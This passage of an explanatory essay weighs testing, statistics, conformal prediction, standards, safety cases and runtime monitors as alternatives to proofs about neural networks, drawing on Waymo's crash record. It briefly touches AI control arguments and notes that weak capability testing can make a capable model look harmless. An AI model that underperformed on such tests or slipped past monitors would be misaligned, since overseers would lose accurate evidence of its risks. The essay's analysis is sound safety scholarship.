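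The size of modern networks is a less decisive objection, because a developer can leave the large network unverified and have it produce something easier to check, such as a control program or a plan, along with a proof that a small program can check. The large network can then be unstable, since nobody acts on its output without a valid proof. This approach looks most promising where engineers already have trustworthy models of the system, as in control systems and ordinary software. It offers much less for open conversation, where the output is the text itself and there is no such model or specification.

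### Using a network's internal workings

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work from a network's weights without an explanation of how those weights solve the task. A proof that used such an explanation might be much shorter. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list.

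For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. For lists of 20 numbers, it would need about 10^36 runs. A shorter proof uses the observation that the network attends most strongly to the largest number and then copies it. This proof only has to compare how strongly the network attends to each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, and to bound everything else. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds on its accuracy.

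The main obstacle was noise in the weights with no pattern that anyone could describe. Each piece of noise is small, but a proof has to assume the worst case for each one, and these worst cases add up, as slack does in interval arithmetic. Since this happens even in a network that only finds a maximum, short proofs about a language model seem a long way off.

The noise is easier to handle if we don't require a proof, because random errors mostly cancel. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a small transformer produces a particular token when the rate is too low to measure by ordinary sampling. One method fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values and extrapolates. For example, if the score for a bad output is normally distributed and its average lies five standard deviations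 below the threshold, the output should occur about once in 3.5 million inputs, even if nobody has ever seen it. The other method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that selection.

Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. However, it may miss failures whose triggers are hard to find, which are the cases that matter most for safety. Extrapolation does not need to find the trigger, but it assumes a shape for the tail of the distribution, and a narrow spike of the kind that makes learning from samples fail would break that assumption. Both methods also require someone to specify the distribution of inputs, which is no easier for chatbot prompts than for the behaviour of pedestrians.

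## Assurance by testing, standards and safety cases

Premise 4 of the argument from missing proofs is that tests cannot cover all possible inputs. Testers of conventional software cannot cover all possible inputs either. They estimate how often the system fails from a sample of cases. How much they can conclude depends on the size of the sample and whether its cases resemble real use, not on the number of possible inputs.

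### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets, and testers draw n of those cases independently. The chance that they see no failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If the true failure rate were 3/n, the chance of passing n tests without a failure would be about e^(−3), or 5%. At any higher rate the chance would be smaller, so n tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the special case of a held-out test with no failures. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure support, at the same confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, whether the system has ten possible inputs or 10^1888. The 3 becomes 4.7 if there is one failure and 7.8 if there are three.

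Under the rule, showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in 10^9 flying hours. To show this, a test with no failures would have to last 3 × 10^9 hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would need 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the ways around this. They took a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a whole ten-hour flight, and calculated that a system which just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. One shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve. In one experiment the failure probability per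 input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that curve and found that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that the 23rd would take 340,000 years to appear. The extrapolation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

Running tests faster than real time helps with some systems. A program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so this approach doesn't help. Many neural networks would benefit, since a computer can run an image classifier on a million photographs in an afternoon. But somebody has to know the right answer for each photograph, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

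*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics. If testers begin by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + x) chance of surviving another x hours, and so only an even chance of lasting as long again. Greater confidence requires strong evidence from outside the test. According to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), requirements of 10^−9 per hour for some safety-critical systems prompted the 1993 paper. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

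None of this work concerns neural networks. No one has statistically demonstrated a failure rate as low as one in 10^9 hours for ordinary flight software, even though people wrote every line of it.

### How far driverless cars have come

Driving has a much less demanding target. In the United States, human drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In a 2016 report for RAND, a policy research organisation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe. By the rule of three, they would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or 275 million, miles without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. GlobalSpec reports that a fleet of 100 cars driving without a break at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years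 to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded, according to Fortune (2016), that developers could not do enough test driving before putting the cars on sale.

Ten years later one company has driven about that first distance. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American urban areas. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

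| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the company's percentages. Three serious crashes are so few that chance could have affected the count. With three events, the 95% upper limit is 7.8 instead of 3, still 87% below the human figure of 58. The evidence for fewer serious injuries is therefore strong if the human figure is right. Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. The national rate implies only about three deaths over this distance, and city streets differ from the national mix of roads.

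A company's own figures need an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than for human drivers. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which of 736 crashes a person would have reported, and they chose 22% of them. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

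Critics quoted by Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection has some force, but other evidence weakens it. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found that the driverless cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. In addition, the reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was largest at intersections (96%) and only 48% in front-to-rear crashes, where automatic braking helps most. Infobae also cites Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, who thinks that such totals can serve as publicity and play down odd cases and minor incidents.

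The record is nonetheless good evidence that a system built around neural networks can be safer than people at a dangerous task, although no theorem covers the networks' training. This evidence covers the whole system, including its maps, its several kinds of sensor and the staff available to help when a car has trouble interpreting a scene.

### A sample of which cases?

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent draws from the cases the system will meet in use. When engineers discussed the RAND figures, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, added that test miles count only if they cover the same range of conditions, at the same frequency, as the human driving they represent.

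A test can give the wrong failure rate for a new setting even if only the frequency of some condition changes. Suppose a car fails once in every 1,000 miles of heavy rain and never otherwise. If heavy rain makes up 1% of the test miles, the measured rate is one failure in 100,000 miles. In a city where it makes up 20% of the miles, the rate is one in 5,000. Testers can correct for this if they record results by weather, but they can't correct for conditions missing from the test. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too little, and none of its cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on city roads mapped beforehand.

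A new software version has no record of its own. Waymo combines the miles of all its versions, explaining that separating them would leave too few for each comparison. The fleet covers more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). If a new version replaced the old one everywhere, three and a half weeks without a serious crash would be enough to show that it does better than human drivers. Showing that it is no worse than earlier versions would require 271 million miles without a serious crash, which would take more than a year. Less severe crashes would reveal a problem sooner. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, about 22 would occur in the next month instead of 11, and the company would probably notice.

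The calculation does not apply when an adversary chooses the inputs, as the attacks on image classifiers showed, because the inputs are no longer drawn at random. For a chatbot, the number of conversations creates a problem even when users are honest. A model that behaves dangerously once in a million conversations will probably pass a test of 100,000, but if it has a billion conversations a day, it will behave dangerously about a thousand times a day.

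### Conformal prediction

A test score describes a network's average performance and gives no warning about a particular answer. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns the answers of any trained network into lists of possible answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. For a network that names skin conditions from photographs, and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

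1. Set aside 999 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
2. For each one, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, list every label whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

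The proof takes two sentences. If the new photograph comes from the same distribution as the 999, its score is equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are sorted together. It is among the lowest 900 with a probability of 90%, and the right label is then on the list. In general, with n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

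probability that the list contains the right label ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee does not depend on the network's size, its training or the dimension of the input. A useless network gets the same guarantee, but its lists are too long to help anyone.

The 90% is an average over new patients and over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 999, the true rate typically lies between 88% and 92%. The method can also fail for every patient in a group and still reach 90% on average, if the group makes up no more than a tenth of patients. One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which requires enough labelled examples from each. Very small error rates need very large calibration sets, just as they need very large samples under the rule of three. If α is one in a billion and there are fewer than about a billion examples, the required position lies beyond the end of the sorted scores, so the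 list has to contain every label.

The proof requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than assuming i.i.d. data, but distribution shift breaks it. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, and on a third of its photographs the network now gives the right label a probability of only 0.1. The lists then miss the right label at least a third of the time, despite their nominal coverage of 90%. They may still look normal. Statisticians can reweight the calibration examples to match the new conditions if they know how much more common each kind of case has become. This does not work for an image unlike any in the calibration set, because there are no similar examples to reweight. Other methods adjust the threshold whenever an error is found, but they control only the long-run average error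 rate and need the right answer soon after each prediction.

### What authorities and standards bodies accept

No major regulator requires a proof that training converges to a global minimum. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for a proof of generalisation. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist or work alongside a pilot. One of its objectives is that the applicant provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. The paper discusses statistical learning theory as a source of such bounds, but the classical ones are vacuous for large networks. An applicant with a large network would in practice have to rely on independent test data, which give a much tighter bound.

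Most of the work goes into making that limit meaningful. The applicant has to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may operate. For a camera that finds runways, these could include ranges of altitude, distance, light and visibility. The applicant then has to show that the training and test data cover the domain, and that the system can detect when its inputs fall outside it. Engineers must therefore give evidence for the i.i.d. assumption instead of taking it for granted. This approach still depends on people listing the right conditions. If nobody lists wet runways that reflect the sun, the data can cover the whole stated domain without including one.

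The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first formal set of rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The industry standard meant to supply the detailed process (EUROCAE ED-324, also published as SAE ARP6983) was still a draft. Developers of aircraft software already trace each requirement through design and testing, and the standard extends this practice to data sets and trained models. Its first edition covers models whose weights stay fixed in service, which avoids the problem of systems that change after approval.

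The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a 2023 standard, describes how to use formal methods, including the kind of proof that verifiers produce for a trained network. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still in preparation in 2025. The series helps engineers state a robustness property and choose a way to check it, but it does not set a level of robustness that a product must reach.

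Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups and fail-safe plans, and take measures against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties do not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have separate EU rules. Technical standards will largely determine what counts as "appropriate", and the European Commission proposed the postponement partly because those standards were late.

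These documents require several kinds of evidence instead of a theorem. A developer can meet every requirement on such a list and still have an unsafe system, because the list includes no explanation of why the items together are enough.

### Arguing that the evidence is enough

A safety case is meant to fill that gap. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and the nuclear and railway industries use them too. The developer writes the case, and someone independent should look for flaws in it.

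For a driverless taxi service, the top claim could be that the cars cause fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers in one city, except in snow. A simple case would divide it into smaller claims:

- The cars never leave the city or start a trip in snow. Tests of the dispatch software support this.
- Within those limits, serious crashes are rarer than with human drivers. Simulations, track tests and supervised driving support this.
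- If a sensor or the main computer fails, the car stops in a safe place. Engineers disable parts deliberately to check.
- An update that makes the cars worse will not reach the whole fleet. Earlier crashes replayed in simulation and a gradual release support this.

A critic can now challenge a particular step, for example by asking how the dispatcher knows that it is about to snow. The format also shows where a theorem would fit. A certificate for a collision-avoidance network or a conformal guarantee for a perception system could support one claim, but someone would still have to argue that the guarantee's assumptions hold on the road.

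In its own account, Waymo separates the two kinds of evidence. Its crash statistics are retrospective, and the company says they do not establish whether a system is safe enough. It decides this before each release by testing the new configuration against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and operations, and it uses the safety case to justify this process. The crash record then shows whether the process has worked so far. This is a sensible way to handle updates, because the evidence from 271 million miles supports the release process even though older versions drove most of those miles. That evidence applies to the next version only if the process stays as strict and the change is of a familiar kind. Moving to freeways or to a very different neural network would weaken the inference.

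*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make for the safety of a general-purpose AI model: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to support by testing, but it becomes weaker as models improve. It also requires testers to draw out the model's full abilities, since a poor test makes a capable model look harmless. The argument from trustworthiness would benefit most from a theory of generalisation, because it concerns behaviour in untested situations.

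A safety case can also be a long document that nobody questions. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and they left many hazards open or unclassified. Reviewers can't check an informal argument line by line as they can a theorem, so its reliability depends much more on their independence and patience.

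### Monitors, fallbacks and narrower use

Engineers can also reduce how much they need to show about the network by adding a runtime monitor, which checks inputs or outputs while the system runs and hands control to a simpler fallback when it detects a problem. For a car, the monitor could be a short program that compares the clear distance ahead with the braking distance, and the fallback could be full braking. Engineers can analyse that program completely, so they can tolerate an unreliable network as long as the monitor and its sensors work.

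If the network fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, a dangerous failure occurs once in 10 million hours, provided that the monitor is no more likely to miss real failures than the artificial ones in its test. Testers could check the first rate in 30,000 hours and the second on 3,000 artificial failures, whereas a direct test would take 30 million hours. But the monitor may miss real failures more often, because fog that hides a pedestrian from the network may also hide her from the monitor.

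Butler and Finelli examined the assumption of independent failures for conventional software, where separate teams write several versions of a program and the system chooses an output by vote. They argue that no feasible experiment could justify the assumption at very low failure rates, and that experiments with such versions are evidence against it. The assumption is even harder to justify for two networks trained on the same photographs, because they can share every gap in the data. It is easier to justify for a monitor that uses a different sensor and a different principle, such as radar and the laws of motion, but independence still hasn't been measured.

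A fallback also requires a safe state. A car can usually stop, a chatbot can decline to answer, and a diagnostic system can pass the case to a doctor, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Stopping or deferring also has drawbacks, since a car that halts in the road can cause a crash, and a diagnostic system that passes on most of its cases is of little use.

Restricting use is cruder but often works better. A service limited to one city, moderate speeds and dry weather encounters fewer kinds of situation, so a test of a given size covers each kind better and the i.i.d. assumption becomes more plausible. Developers can gradually widen the limits as evidence grows. This is hard to do with a general-purpose chatbot, which is useful because it accepts almost any request.

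### Medicines and bridges

Many people answer the argument from missing proofs by saying that society already relies on things nobody can derive from first principles. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not discover how it works until 1971. Regulators approve a medicine mainly because randomised trials show that patients who take it do better than those who do not. On this view, demanding theorems about deep learning sets a standard that hardly any useful technology has met.

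The comparison with medicine holds for average performance. A clinical trial and a held-out test both measure an outcome on a sample to draw a conclusion about a population, and neither requires knowledge of the mechanism. The list of patients who should not take a drug even serves as a kind of operational design domain. But trials can miss harms. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect, its rate could still be one in 1,000, or 10,000 cases among ten million users. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors and regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, and the IIHS wants federal crash data that would allow the same for driverless cars.

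The comparison with drug testing fails in other respects. Developers may replace a network every month, whereas a drug's composition stays the same. Attackers search for inputs that make a network fail, but nobody searches the population for a patient whom a drug will kill. A bad reaction in one patient seldom means a bad reaction in all, because patients differ. Copies of a network are identical, so an unusual road marking that causes an error in one car will cause the same error in every car of the fleet that passes it.

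Tests give less assurance about a neural network than about a bridge. A bridge that carries 100 tonnes will also carry 90, because stress changes gradually with load, so a few tests at the extremes cover everything in between. Engineers then add a margin of safety. A neural network that gives the correct answer for one image may still be wrong about another whose colours differ slightly, unless someone has proved otherwise. Bridge designers can also use well-tested laws of mechanics to predict how an unbuilt bridge will behave. The theories of training described earlier predict losses and learning rates, but they cannot yet predict a network's behaviour in this way.

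Aircraft software is the closest precedent, since it is discontinuous too and no test can show that it meets its target. Johnson and Butler recount in *Design for Validation* that the Airbus A320 was certified although a regulatory official admitted that nobody could fully verify its software. Authorities accepted a disciplined process instead, and decades of service have largely supported that decision. But part of that process cannot be applied to a trained network. Reviewers can read each line of flight software and ask which requirement it serves, which they cannot do for a weight. Tasks such as recognising a pedestrian also lack a complete requirement to trace a weight to.

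### Premise 4 and the size of the claim

Tests cannot cover every possible input, but for many purposes they do not need to. If the cases in use resemble the cases in the test, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000 for any network, and a few hundred million miles were enough to compare self-driving cars with human drivers on serious injuries. When a moderate failure rate is acceptable and nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail, premise 4 is no reason to doubt a well-tested system.

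The premise still applies to failures that must be rarer than anyone can measure, to conditions the tests left out, and to attackers. Safety cases, monitors and restrictions help with the first two by adding other kinds of evidence, though the strength of that evidence is partly a matter of judgement. Certificates of robustness to attack cover only small changes to known inputs, and only for some networks. Testing a chatbot that accepts any text from anyone can reveal successful attacks but cannot rule out others.
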